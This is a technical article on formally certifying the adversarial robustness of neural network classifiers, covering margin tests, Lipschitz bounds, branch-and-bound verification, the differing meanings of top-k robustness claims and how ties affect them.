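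Some classifiers avoid the problem. *(Seemingly) Impossible Theorems in Constructive Mathematics (2019)* cites a constructive proof that the infimum is positive if the function is also quasi-convex, meaning that its value between two points never exceeds the larger of its values at those points. A linear classifier's margin over any one rival is linear and therefore quasi-convex, so we can find a fixed lead over each rival and take the smallest. A ReLU network with rational weights divides a box with rational corners into finitely many pieces, and the difference between two logits is linear on each piece. The smallest difference occurs at a corner of some piece. These corners are also rational, so we can find the fixed lead by comparing finitely many fractions.

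### Tests that supply the lead

A certificate avoids the fan theorem by providing the fixed lead directly. Let L be a lower bound on A's logit throughout the ball, and let Uⱼ be an upper bound on the logit of rival j. The margin test is passed if L > Uⱼ for every rival. At every x in the ball, we then have

(logit of A) − (logit of j) ≥ L − Uⱼ > 0.

There are finitely many rivals, so the differences L − Uⱼ have a minimum. Half of this minimum is a valid r, and it is rational if the bounds are rational. The proof uses neither Markov's principle nor compactness.

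In the earlier toy network, with logits ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) for A and ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.1) for B, the enclosures at ε = 0.1 around (0.6, 0.4) were [0.5, 1.1] and [0, 0.3]. The test proves that A leads by at least 0.2, although its smallest lead in this ball is 0.5, at the corner (0.5, 0.5).

The test can fail even when both enclosures are as narrow as possible. Let A's logit be 2t + 1 and B's be 2t, for t between −1 and 1. The exact ranges are [−1, 3] for A and [−2, 2] for B. They overlap, so the test fails. It shows only that A's logit minus B's is at least −1 − 2 = −3, although the difference is 1 for every t. The bound is loose because it subtracts B's highest logit, which occurs at t = 1, from A's lowest, which occurs at t = −1.

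The solution is to bound the difference directly. If the last layer is linear, we can subtract B's weights from A's before substituting any intervals. Here this gives (2 − 2)t + 1 = 1, with the enclosure [1, 1]. Subtracting first never makes the bound worse, because for each input h to the last layer, with weight a for A and b for B, the minimum of (a − b)h is at least the minimum of ah minus the maximum of bh. So any claim that passes the test with separate enclosures also passes with differences, and the example shows that some claims pass only with differences.

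Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, build the subtraction into the network. They add a final layer whose single output should be positive, with extra units that take maximums when there are several conditions, such as one for each rival. If the smallest value of this output over the ball is positive, it is the margin by which the property holds. Their formulas treat exact ties inconsistently, because they write robustness with "≥", which a tie satisfies, but their counterexample search accepts any output of at most zero, which includes a tie. A unique-winner claim requires the strict inequality, ">".

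Subtracting in the last layer isn't always enough. In the toy network at ε = 0.2, the separate enclosures are [0.2, 1.4] and [0, 0.5], and subtracting them gives a lower bound of −0.3. The two logits come from different neurons, so no weights cancel. A linear bound keeps more of the connection between them. Bunel and colleagues describe one from a verifier called Planet, in which a neuron with input n between l < 0 and u > 0 satisfies

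ReLU(n) ≤ u(n − l)/(u − l).

B's neuron has l = −0.3 and u = 0.5, so B's logit is at most 0.625(n + 0.3), where n = x₁ − x₂ − 0.1. A's neuron is always on, so its logit is exactly 2x₁ − x₂. Subtracting gives

(logit of A) − (logit of B) ≥ 1.375x₁ − 0.375x₂ − 0.125.

The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.6, where it equals 0.2. This proves the claim without splitting the ball. The bound is exact here because A's actual lead at that corner is also 0.2. *FocusBranch* (2026), a verifier for attacks that alter a limited number of input coordinates, also computes linear lower bounds on the margin itself, working backwards from it through the network.

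### Using a limit on the rate of change

We can also start from the clean margin, which is A's lead over a rival at the centre of the ball, and limit how much of it a perturbation can remove. Suppose the difference between the two logits changes by at most K times the distance moved. K is then a Lipschitz constant of the difference. At any point within ε of the centre, the difference is at least

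clean margin − εK,

so A beats that rival throughout the ball if the clean margin is greater than εK.

In the toy network, the clean margin at (0.6, 0.4) is 0.7. The logit difference between A and B changes fastest where B's neuron is off, where it equals 2x₁ − x₂. Moving each coordinate by at most ε changes this by at most 3ε, so K = 3 for the ℓ∞ norm. At ε = 0.2, the perturbation can reduce the margin by at most 0.6, so A still leads by at least 0.1. Bounding the logits separately gives constants of 3 for A and 2 for B, so K = 5. At the same ε, the bound on the loss is then 1.0, which exceeds the margin, and the test fails. The test works for radii below 0.7/3 ≈ 0.233 with K = 3, but only below 0.14 with K = 5. The first tie occurs at a radius of 4/15 ≈ 0.267, at the point (1/3, 2/3).

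For a linear classifier, K depends only on the differences between A's weights and the rival's. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) proves the test with K equal to the sum of the absolute differences for the ℓ∞ norm, and to the square root of the sum of the squared differences for ℓ2. If the weight differences are 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2 and the clean margin is 0.12, K is 1.0 for ℓ∞ and about 0.62 for ℓ2, so the certified radii are 0.12 for ℓ∞ and about 0.19 for ℓ2. If the input values have no limits, no larger radius can be certified, because an attacker can choose a perturbation that reduces the margin by exactly εK.

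For deeper networks, Steunou and colleagues multiply a Lipschitz constant for the first, linear part by one for the rest. If the Euclidean change in the whole logit vector is at most the product L times the distance the input moves, then the difference between any two logits changes by at most √2·L times that distance, because the difference is the dot product of the logit vector with a vector of length √2. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the clean margin must exceed about 0.71 for this bound to prove a unique winner.

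Such products are quick to compute but often much too large. According to *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, finding the exact constant of a ReLU network is NP-hard, and even approximating it well is intractable in general. An overestimate only causes the test to reject some true claims, but an underestimate can make it accept false ones. The paper cites evidence that CLEVER, a fast statistical method, can underestimate the constant considerably, so CLEVER's estimates can't support a certificate.

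### Splitting the ball until the bounds suffice

When a test fails, branch and bound splits the ball and tries again. For an ℓ∞ ball, the procedure keeps a list of boxes and starts with the whole ball. It then repeats these steps:

1. Take the oldest box on the list and compute a lower bound on m there. If the bound is positive, record it and discard the box.
2. Otherwise, approximate m at the centre of the box. If the approximation proves that m is negative there, stop and report that point as a counterexample.
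3. Otherwise, cut every side of the box in half, add the smaller boxes to the end of the list, and use more accurate approximations from now on.

If the list becomes empty, A wins throughout the ball, and half of the smallest recorded bound is a valid r. Bunel and colleagues present several verifiers as versions of this branch-and-bound method. Their general algorithm calculates the minimum of m and stops when the upper and lower bounds on that minimum differ by less than a small tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.001, it could stop with bounds of −0.0004 and 0.0005, which don't settle whether A wins. For verification, they compare each bound with zero instead.

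The procedure halts whenever A has a positive uniform lead. Suppose m is at least r everywhere, and consider a box that extends a distance h from its centre in every coordinate. A linear layer multiplies the half-widths of interval bounds by the absolute values of its weights, and a ReLU never widens an interval. So the enclosure for each difference of logits has a half-width of at most Ch, where C depends only on the network. The enclosure contains the difference at the centre of the box, which is at least r, so its lower end is at least r − 2Ch. This is positive once h is below r/(2C). Repeated halving makes the boxes that small after finitely many rounds, and the program then discards every remaining box. If the program must also approximate the weights, the extra error shrinks as the accuracy improves, and the argument still works.

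The cost can grow without limit as r shrinks. Change the logits in the earlier example to 2t + δ and 2t, so that A always leads by δ, and compare separate enclosures. On a piece of half-width h, A's lowest value minus B's highest is δ − 4h. Every piece must therefore have a half-width below δ/4:

| A's lead δ | Equal pieces needed when halving |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 64 |
| 0.01 | 512 |
| 0.001 | 4,096 |
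| 0 | no number is enough |

With d inputs, halving the lead can multiply the number of boxes by 2ᵈ, which is about 10²³⁶ for a 784-pixel image. Bounding the difference avoids this growth, because it proves this particular claim immediately for any positive δ. Verifiers that split on neuron states also avoid dividing every pixel's range, though the number of state combinations can be enormous too.

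The test networks in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) make this cancellation harder to find. Each contains two identical copies of a network with random weights. The final layer subtracts one copy's output from the other's and adds a positive constant, so the output always equals that constant. The verifier must prove that the output is positive, but the two copies use separate neurons and cancel only in the final layer. The constant is the margin, and the experimenters can change it without changing the rest of the network. Bunel and colleagues report that small margins are significantly harder to prove, but they caution that networks with random weights may not be representative of real ones.

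If A ties with a rival at some point of the ball but never falls behind, the procedure never halts. However often the program splits the ball, some box contains the tie. A sound lower bound on m in that box can't be positive, so the program can't discard the box. Because m is never negative, the program never finds a counterexample either. In the toy network this happens at ε = 4/15, where A and B tie at one corner of the ball. It would also happen with Julian and Richman's function as the margin, even though A would lead at every input that a program could supply.

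If a rival strictly leads at some point, it also leads in a small region around that point. The program takes the oldest box first, so it eventually tests a centre inside that region and stops. So the procedure halts with the right answer unless the minimum of m is exactly zero, and it semidecides whether A has a positive uniform lead. A verifier that splits on ReLU states and solves the resulting linear problems in exact rational arithmetic can also detect a minimum of zero, because it doesn't rely on ever smaller boxes.

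The main loop in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) runs until no unresolved pieces remain or time runs out. A timeout may be due to a tie, a very small positive lead, or a larger lead that the bounds were too loose to prove.

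## What can a certified top-k claim mean, and which versions are weaker?

When two labels tie somewhere in the ball, there is no unique winner to certify, but it may not matter which of the two wins. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) gives the example of an image with two subjects, where the choice between their labels may be arbitrary. A claim that names both labels can still be true. Such claims are usually called "top-k", but the term covers several different claims, one of which can be false even when a single label wins easily.

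### Four claims about one ball

Let x₀ be the centre of the ball, and let the labels be numbered from highest to lowest logit at x₀. The order 2-1-3 then describes an input where label 2 has the highest logit, label 1 the second highest and label 3 the third. As in Leino and Fredrikson, let Fᵏ(x) be the set of labels whose logit at x is at least as large as the k-th highest logit there, where the superscript k is an index. If labels 1, 2 and 3 have logits 5, 3 and 1, then F¹(x) = {1} and F²(x) = {1, 2}. For now, let the logits at x₀ all differ, so that Fᵏ(x₀) contains exactly k labels. Ties may still occur elsewhere in the ball.

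In this notation, the unique-winner claim for label 1 is that F¹(x) = {1} for every x in the ball. The four other claims are:

- Top-k membership: a named label ℓ stays among the k highest, so ℓ ∈ Fᵏ(x) for every x in the ball.
- Fixed top-k set: the same k labels stay on top, in any order, so Fᵏ(x) = Fᵏ(x₀) for every x in the ball.
- Relaxed top-K robustness: there is a k ≤ K such that Fᵏ(x) = Fᵏ(x₀) for every x in the ball.
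- Candidate set: every winner belongs to a named set S, so F¹(x) ⊆ S for every x in the ball.

Leino and Fredrikson define the second and third versions. *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2019) proves the first for a classifier that ranks labels by how often a network chooses them when random noise is added to the input.

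A label drops out of the top k only if at least k others overtake it at the same input. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that shows why "at the same input" matters. The attacker can change one patch of an image arbitrarily, and the classifier takes a vote over many copies of the image, each with a different part visible. Of 17 copies, nine vote for "panda", four for "cat" and four for "dog". The patch affects three of the copies that vote for "panda", so the attacker can reduce "panda" to six votes and raise either "cat" or "dog" to seven. Comparing "panda" with each rival separately therefore suggests that it could fall to third place. But raising both rivals to at least six takes four votes, and the attacker controls only three, so "panda" stays in the top two.

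A unique winner implies three of the four claims. If F¹(x) = {1} throughout the ball, then label 1 is in every Fᵏ(x), relaxed top-K robustness holds with k = 1, and any set that contains label 1 is a candidate set. The candidate set {1} is equivalent to the unique winner, because some label always has the highest logit. A fixed top-1 set is also equivalent, but a unique winner doesn't imply a fixed top-k set for larger k.

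### Why a fixed top-2 set is not a weaker claim

Suppose labels 1, 2 and 3 have logits 5, 2.1 − t and 2, where t lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and the centre is t = 0. Label 1 leads by at least 2.4 everywhere, so the unique-winner claim is true. But label 3 overtakes label 2 once t exceeds 0.1, which changes the top-2 set from {1, 2} to {1, 3} and makes the fixed top-2 claim false.

Leino and Fredrikson use a diagram of such a case to show that requiring the top-k set to stay the same does not relax ordinary robustness. They wanted a robustness counterpart to top-k accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right label is among the k highest. Any prediction that is correct under top-1 accuracy is also correct under top-2, so the robustness counterpart should also become easier to satisfy as k grows.

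A fixed set fails to do this because it depends on a different gap for each k. Call the labels in the set insiders and the rest outsiders. The set stays fixed exactly when every insider has a higher logit than every outsider throughout the ball, so the lead that a proof must establish is

(lowest insider's logit) − (highest outsider's logit).

For k = 1, the relevant gap is the winner's lead over its closest rival. For k = 2, it is the gap between second and third place, which can be small or zero no matter how large the winner's lead is. A fixed top-2 claim therefore doesn't require separating the top two labels from each other, but it does require separating the second label from the third.

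Conversely, the top-2 set can stay fixed while the top label changes. In *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Akshay and colleagues (2025) show an MNIST image that a network correctly labels "4" and a version within a perturbation of 0.05 that it labels "9". They report that the image is still top-2 robust, with 4 and 9 as the two labels.

A fixed top-k set implies the three weaker claims. Each class in the set stays in the top k. Every winner is in the set, so the set is also a candidate set. Relaxed top-K robustness holds for any K ≥ k.

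Relaxed top-K robustness avoids the problem with fixed sets because it allows any k up to K. In the example with logits 5, 2.1 − t and 2, relaxed top-2 robustness holds because k = 1 works. Raising K weakens the claim because it allows more choices of k. If more than one k works, the resulting sets are nested. Leino and Fredrikson describe them as the sets of labels that are "safe" to predict.

The relaxed claim also implies a candidate set and one membership claim. If the top-k set is fixed for some k ≤ K, then at every x in the ball

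F¹(x) ⊆ Fᵏ(x) = Fᵏ(x₀) ⊆ Fᴷ(x₀),

so every winner is one of the K labels that were highest at the centre. Label 1 belongs to Fᵏ(x₀), which equals Fᵏ(x), so it also stays in the top K. The other labels in Fᴷ(x₀) may not. In the same example, label 2 falls to third place although relaxed top-2 robustness holds.

### One k for the whole ball, or one for each input?

Leino and Fredrikson's printed definition of relaxed top-K robustness puts the quantifiers in the other order, requiring that for every x in the ball there is a k ≤ K with Fᵏ(x) = Fᵏ(x₀). Read literally, this lets k depend on x. The distinction is similar to that between a lead at each point and a fixed lead across the ball, but here the two statements differ even in ordinary mathematics.

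Suppose that K = 2 and the ball contains inputs with the label orders 1-2-3 (at the centre), 2-1-3 and 1-3-2. At 2-1-3 the winner has changed, but the top-2 set is still {1, 2}, so k = 2 works. At 1-3-2 the top-2 set has changed to {1, 3}, but label 1 still wins, so k = 1 works. This example satisfies the printed definition, although neither value of k works for both of these inputs.

With continuous logits, every input can have the same top-1 or top-2 set as the centre even though neither k = 1 nor k = 2 works for all inputs. For example, let the logits of labels 1, 2 and 3 be 2, 1 − 2t and 0 for t between −1 and 1, with the centre at t = 0. The order is 1-2-3 between −0.5 and 0.5, so both values of k work there. Below −0.5 the order is 2-1-3 and only k = 2 works, while above 0.5 it is 1-3-2 and only k = 1 works. At t = −0.5, labels 1 and 2 tie for first place and k = 2 still works. At t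 = 0.5, labels 2 and 3 tie for second place and k = 1 still works.

The rest of the paper shows that Leino and Fredrikson mean one k for the whole ball. They explain the definition as top-k robustness "for some k", and describe a set of at most K labels that "remains invariant" under perturbation. Their certificate computes a margin for each k from the logits at the centre and accepts if at least one is positive, so the k it finds applies to the whole ball. In the correctness proof in their *Supplementary Material*, they restate the definition with k chosen before the perturbed input.

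Afzal and colleagues repeat the printed definition and build a verification query from it. To refute relaxed top-K robustness, their query searches for a single perturbed input at which every top-k set from k = 1 to K has changed. With the logits 2, 1 − 2t and 0, no such input exists, so an exact verifier would report that the claim is true. Leino and Fredrikson's certificate would reject the same case, because the gaps between labels 1 and 2 and between labels 2 and 3 are both 1 at the centre, and each can change by 2 within the ball. The two methods therefore certify different claims under the same name, so their success rates are not directly comparable.

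The literal reading still implies that every winner is in Fᴷ(x₀) and that label 1 stays in the top K, even if k changes with x, because the argument treats each x separately. But it doesn't guarantee a set that stays on top throughout the ball.

### Why a candidate set is weaker than a fixed set

For a fixed set, every insider must beat every outsider. For a candidate set, it is enough that some insider beats each outsider, and different insiders may do so at different inputs. To see that this is the same as F¹(x) ⊆ S, suppose first that every winner at x is an insider. That winner's logit is strictly higher than every outsider's, since an outsider that equalled it would be a winner too. Conversely, an outsider that loses to some insider at x can't be a winner there. The lead that a proof must establish is now

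(highest insider's logit) − (highest outsider's logit).

The lead of the highest logit in S over the highest logit outside it is at least as large as the lead for a fixed set, which is measured from the lowest logit in S. Adding a label to S can't reduce this lead, because it can't lower the highest logit in S or raise the highest one outside. With the logits 2, 1 − 2t and 0, the set {1, 2} always has a lead of at least 2, because label 1 alone beats label 3 by that much. Label 2 may fall behind label 3 without affecting the claim.

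It's also possible that no single insider beats the outsiders everywhere. Let the logits be 3t + 1, −3t and −1 for t between −1 and 1:

| t | Logit of label 1 | Logit of label 2 | Logit of label 3 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | 3 | −1 | 2-3-1 |
| 0 (centre) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1-2-3 |
| 1 | 4 | −3 | −1 | 1-3-2 |

The larger of the first two logits reaches its minimum of 0.5 at t = −1/6, where the two are equal, so {1, 2} is a candidate set with a lead of at least 1.5. But each of its labels is in third place somewhere in the ball, so neither has top-2 membership throughout. Relaxed top-2 robustness also fails on both readings, because at t = −1 the top-1 set is {2} and the top-2 set is {2, 3}.

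A candidate set can differ from the set of labels that score highest at the centre. Suppose the logits are 2, 1 and 3t, with t between −1 and 1 and the centre at t = 0. Label 3 is last at the centre but wins when t is above 2/3, while label 2 never wins because label 1 always scores higher. So {1, 3} is a candidate set. The top-1 and top-2 sets both change as t varies, and the only top-k set that stays fixed is the full set of three labels.

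Top-k membership of one label doesn't imply a useful candidate set, because it doesn't restrict which labels can rank above it. If label 1 is always in the top two, every other label could still win somewhere in the ball.

Verifiers can build a candidate set by excluding labels one at a time. *DeepSafe* (2017) does this for a network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that gives one of five turning advisories. For a region of inputs with one expected advisory, a solver checks separately whether the network ever gives each of the others. The solver excluded all the others in 18 regions. In later experiments on the same system, *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) reports 177 regions with some proof of safety. The proof excluded every wrong label in 125 of them and only specific wrong labels in the other 52. In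 each of those 52 regions, the remaining labels form a candidate set. Checking only for a unique winner would have missed these guarantees, which cover about 29% of the 177 regions.

Leino and Fredrikson consider a similar requirement for ACAS Xu, that an advisory may change only to a neighbouring one, such as from "left" to "hard left". They express it through affinity robustness, which requires the top-k set to stay fixed and lie within one of several permitted groups of labels. This is stronger than the requirement itself. If the top advisory switches only between "left" and "hard left" while "clear of conflict" sometimes ranks second, the top-2 set changes, but the aircraft never receives a forbidden advisory.

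With three labels, all these claims differ only in which label orders they allow in the ball. The table uses K = 2 and the order 1-2-3 at the centre, and leaves out orders with ties.

| Claim | Orders that may occur | Other claims in the table that follow |
|---|---|---|
| Label 1 is the unique winner | 1-2-3, 1-3-2 | relaxed top-2 (both readings), candidate set, membership |
| Fixed top-2 set {1, 2} | 1-2-3, 2-1-3 | relaxed top-2 (both readings), candidate set, membership |
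| Relaxed top-2, one k for the ball | only those in the first row, or only those in the second | relaxed top-2 (k may vary), candidate set, membership |
| Relaxed top-2, k may vary | 1-2-3, 1-3-2, 2-1-3 | candidate set, membership |
| Candidate set {1, 2} | 1-2-3, 1-3-2, 2-1-3, 2-3-1 | none |
| Top-2 membership of label 1 | 1-2-3, 1-3-2, 2-1-3, 3-1-2 | none |

The implications in the last column also hold for longer label lists and larger K, provided that k ≤ K for the fixed set and that the candidate set is Fᴷ(x₀).

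### Membership of a label that nobody knows

Jia and colleagues prove their membership theorem for an arbitrary label, but in their experiments they apply it to the true label of each test image. Zhou and colleagues include the true label in their definition, calling an image "k-certified" if its true label stays in the top k under every permitted attack.

Leino and Fredrikson object that a guarantee about the true label can't work for new inputs, because that label is unknown when a classifier is in use. They also reject using the network's predicted label instead. People use top-k predictions because any of the k labels might be correct, so Leino and Fredrikson consider a guarantee for just one of them insufficient.

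Another solution is to certify every label in Fᵏ(x₀). Jia and colleagues' method gives each label a radius within which it stays in the top k. Within the smallest of these radii, all k labels stay in the top k, so no other label can enter and the top-k set is fixed. As Leino and Fredrikson point out, this returns to the claim that isn't a relaxation. With the logits 5, 2.1 − t and 2, label 1 stays in the top two at any radius, but label 2 does so only up to a radius of 0.1. The set is therefore certified only up to 0.1, even though label 1 still wins by at least 2.4 at a radius of 0.5.

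The objection rules out promising a user that the true label will stay in the list. Membership is still useful on a test set with known labels, where it can show how often the true label would stay. A program could also report each label's result separately, here that label 1 is certain to stay in the top two and label 2 is not. This doesn't require knowing the true label, but if label 2 is correct, the user has no guarantee that it will stay.

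### Ties at the k-th place

If the k-th and (k+1)-th highest logits are equal, Fᵏ(x) contains more than k labels. For example, the logits 3, 2, 2 and 1 give F²(x) = {1, 2, 3}, and F³(x) is the same set. Leino and Fredrikson describe relaxed top-K robustness as a set of at most K labels, which is correct only without such ties. If two labels have equal logits that exceed all the others throughout the ball, F¹ is the same pair at every point, so the top-1 set is fixed under their definition even though there is no unique winner.

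Ties away from the centre also matter. With logits 5, 2.1 − t and 2, labels 2 and 3 tie at t = 0.1, so the top-2 set there is {1, 2, 3}. Labels 1 and 2 are still in the set, but it now includes label 3 as well. Certifying every member of the original set therefore shows that none of them leaves, but doesn't show that the set is fixed unless ties at the k-th place are ruled out.

A tie at the centre breaks Leino and Fredrikson's proof that their certificate is sound. The proof assumes "without loss of generality" that the logits at the perturbed input all differ, but it instead needs Fᵏ(x₀) to have exactly k labels. Suppose K = 2, the logits at the centre are 3, 2, 2 and −10, and no difference between two logits can change by more than 2 within the ball. Then F²(x₀) = {1, 2, 3}, and each of these labels leads label 4 by at least 12, so the certificate accepts x₀. But elsewhere in the ball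 the logits could be 2.4, 2.6, 2 and −10. There the top-1 set is {2} instead of {1}, and the top-2 set is {1, 2} instead of {1, 2, 3}, so relaxed top-2 robustness does not hold.

The fix is to count the labels in Fᵏ(x₀) and accept only if there are exactly k. The certificate proves that, throughout the ball, every label in this set scores strictly above every label outside it. The k-th highest score at any x in the ball is therefore the lowest score in the set, so Fᵏ(x) = Fᵏ(x₀) even if some labels in the set tie with each other.

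Other papers handle ties differently. Jia and colleagues' classifier returns exactly k labels, and their prediction algorithm breaks ties between counts at random. Zhou and colleagues treat a rival that could tie with the true label as having overtaken it, which is the safest choice. Afzal and colleagues' query searches for an outsider with a strictly higher logit than some insider, and their proof assumes that the top-k sets at both inputs have the same size. If an outsider only ties with an insider, Fᵏ(x) grows but the query finds no violation. A successful check therefore proves only that no outsider ever scores higher than an insider.

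Breaking ties arbitrarily doesn't make exact top-k sets computable. Suppose a program could always name two labels with the highest logits, given only approximations of the logits. For any two labels A and B with logits a and b, we could add a third label C with logit |a| + |b| + 1, which is higher than both. The program would have to name C and a winner between A and B, but no program can always find that winner from approximations.

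Relaxed top-K robustness makes this easier at a single input, because the program may choose k. The difference g between the highest and (K + 1)-th highest logits is the sum of the K gaps between consecutively ranked logits, so at least one of those gaps is g/K or more. If g is positive, the program can find a positive gap by refining its approximations, and the labels above that gap form a set of at most K. The search runs forever only if at least K + 1 labels tie for first place.

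In a ball, g can be large everywhere even if, for every k, the gap after k-th place closes somewhere. For the logits 2, 1 − 2t and 0 with K = 2, g is at least 2 at every input, but the gap after first place closes at t = −0.5 and the gap after second place closes at t = 0.5. The candidate set {1, 2} only requires the higher of its two logits to stay above label 3's, so either gap can close.

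## How is a top-k claim decided from computed bounds?

Once a verifier has computed an enclosure for every logit, a program can test any of these claims by comparing fractions. Suppose a classifier has four labels, and its enclosures over some ball are:

| Label | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 5.5 |
| C | 2 | 4.5 |
| D | 0 | 1 |

A has the highest lower bound, 5, but this does not exceed B's upper bound of 5.5. The lower bounds of the other three labels do not exceed A's upper bound of 6. So these bounds do not certify a unique winner.

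### Four tests on the same bounds

To find a candidate set, the program takes the highest lower bound, here 5, and removes every label whose upper bound is below it. This removes C and D, which can't win anywhere because A always scores higher, and leaves {A, B} as a candidate set. With m labels, this takes fewer than 2m comparisons. The result is the smallest set that the bounds can justify, because they allow any remaining label to score its upper bound while all the others score their lower bounds, in which case it would win or tie.

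For a fixed top-k set, the lowest lower bound inside the set must exceed the highest upper bound outside it. The program doesn't have to try every set of k labels. If a set passes, each insider's lower bound exceeds each outsider's upper bound, and therefore its lower bound too. So the only set that can pass contains the k labels with the highest lower bounds:

| k | Set | Lowest lower bound inside | Highest upper bound outside | Result |
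|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 5 | 5.5 | not certified |
| 2 | A, B | 4 | 4.5 | not certified |
| 3 | A, B, C | 2 | 1 | certified |

The program sorts the labels by lower bound, then works up from the bottom of the list, tracking the highest upper bound so far. This tests every k in one pass. Sorting takes more computation than the pass, at roughly 10,000 comparisons for 1,000 labels.

Relaxed top-K robustness holds if any row up to K passes, so checking it takes no further work. Here the bounds certify it for K = 3 but not for K = 2.

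For top-k membership, the program counts the rivals whose upper bound exceeds the label's lower bound. If fewer than k do, the label stays in the top k. Only B can overtake A, so A is always in the top two. Both A and C can overtake B, so the bounds guarantee only that B is in the top three. Testing one label takes m − 1 comparisons.

Each comparison can also use a lower bound on the difference between two logits, which often proves more than separate enclosures of the two logits do. A unique-winner claim needs m − 1 of these bounds. A fixed top-k set needs k(m − k), one for each pair of a label in the set and a label outside it. With 1,000 labels, a unique-winner claim needs 999 bounds and a fixed top-5 set needs 4,975. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) describes training methods that compute a lower bound on the margin between the correct class and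 the others. Separate bounds for each rival would also give a top-k membership test for the correct class, by counting the rivals whose bound is negative. They would not suffice for a fixed top-2 set, which also requires the second label to score higher than every label outside the set.

### Two networks with the same enclosures

When one of these tests fails, some choice of values within the enclosures breaks the claim. For the fixed top-2 set, B could be at 4 while C is at 4.5. But the network may never produce those two values for the same input. Consider two networks with one input t between −1 and 1:

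| Label | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.5 + 0.5t | 5.5 − 0.5t |
| B | 4.75 + 0.75t | 4.75 + 0.75t |
| C | 3.25 + 1.25t | 3.25 − 1.25t |
| D | 0.5 + 0.5t | 0.5 + 0.5t |

Both networks have exactly the enclosures in the example. In the first network, all the logits rise together. A leads B by at least 0.5, B leads C by at least 1, and C leads D by at least 2, so A is the unique winner and every top-k set is fixed. In the second network, B exceeds A at t = 1 (5.5 to 5), and C exceeds B at t = −1 (4.5 to 4). A test that uses only the enclosures gives the same result for both networks, so a sound one cannot certify A as the unique winner in either.

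### What "decidable" covers

It is decidable whether given rational bounds pass a test, because the test compares only finitely many fractions. If the bounds fail, that doesn't show that the claim is false.

The claim about the exact logits is still only semidecidable when a program has only approximations of those logits. As with a unique winner, repeated splitting ends in a proof exactly when the required lead is positive throughout the ball. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* uses a notion of approximation that lets us show this for all the claims at once. A finite collection of boxes with rational corners approximates a closed, bounded set if it contains the set with a margin on every side. For example, [−0.1, 1.1] approximates [0, 1], but [0, 2] does not, because it leaves no margin at 0.

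If a strict claim holds for every logit vector that the ball produces, those vectors all lie some distance from the nearest tie that would break the claim. Small enough boxes can then cover them without touching such a tie, and each box passes the test. If an input in the ball produces a tie that breaks the claim, every collection of boxes that covers the logit vectors with some margin includes vectors on both sides of the tie, so the search never ends.

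The claims differ in which two logits have to stay apart:

| Claim | Logits that must stay apart |
|---|---|
| Unique winner | the highest and the second highest |
| Fixed top-k set | the k-th highest and the (k + 1)-th highest |
| Relaxed top-K robustness | the k-th and (k + 1)-th highest, for one k up to K |
| Candidate set | the highest inside the set and the highest outside it |
| Top-k membership | the label and the k-th highest of its rivals |

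A tie between B and C blocks the fixed top-2 claim for {A, B}, just as a tie between A and B blocks the claim that A wins. A fixed top-k claim therefore still needs a gap, but between the k-th and (k+1)-th scores rather than the first and second. The claim that a single label is in the top k allows a tie with its k-th highest rival, but a program that refines approximations can't confirm an exact tie, so in practice it has to find a gap there too.

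### When some gap must be large enough

If the logits at the centre are spread widely enough, at least one top-k set is fixed. Let s be the highest logit minus the lowest. The m − 1 gaps between neighbours in the ranking add up to s, so the largest gap is at least s/(m − 1).

Suppose no logit moves by more than r within the ball, and let g be the gap between the k-th and (k + 1)-th logits at the centre. An insider can fall by at most r and an outsider can rise by at most r, so throughout the ball

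(lowest insider's logit) − (highest outsider's logit) ≥ g − 2r.

The top-k set is therefore fixed if g > 2r. Since the largest gap is at least s/(m − 1), some k below m works whenever

s > 2r(m − 1).

We can't lower this threshold without knowing more about the network. If the logits are 6, 4, 2 and 0 and r = 1, then s = 2r(m − 1) = 6, and any two neighbouring logits could tie. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary. In the running example, suppose the logits at the centre are the midpoints 5.5, 4.75, 3.25 and 0.5. C can move the furthest, so r = 1.25. The spread of 5 is below the threshold of 7.5, but the top-3 set is still fixed because the gap between C and D is 2.75, which exceeds 2r = 2.5.

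The k for which a set can be certified may be too large to be useful. If 999 labels have nearly equal logits and one label is far behind, the only certified set may contain all 999. Adding a dummy label with a logit of −1,000 would guarantee a fixed set but provide no information about the real labels. The condition also becomes harder to meet as the number of labels grows. With r = 0.1, the spread must exceed 1.8 for ten labels and 199.8 for 1,000.

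We can keep the set small by applying the same argument to the top of the ranking. If the highest logit exceeds the (K + 1)-th by more than 2rK, at least one of the first K gaps between consecutive logits is larger than 2r, so some set of at most K labels is fixed. If all the logits are equal, every label is a winner and only the full list can be certified.

### Writing the claim for a verifier

A verifier that accepts general queries needs the claim as a formula, usually written in VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB query describes a counterexample, and the verifier proves the claim by showing that no input satisfies the query. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives the language a formal grammar that joins comparisons with "and" and "or" but has no "not". *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that, in the earlier version, users who want to prove a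 property for all inputs must first negate it by hand.

In the running example, let a, b, c and d be the logits, and let A and B rank first and second at the centre. A counterexample is an input in the ball that satisfies the formula on the right:

| Claim | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| A is the unique winner | b ≥ a or c ≥ a or d ≥ a |
| Fixed top-2 set {A, B} | c ≥ a or d ≥ a or c ≥ b or d ≥ b |
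| Candidate set {A, B} | (c ≥ a and c ≥ b) or (d ≥ a and d ≥ b) |
| Top-2 membership of A | (b > a and c > a) or (b > a and d > a) or (c > a and d > a) |
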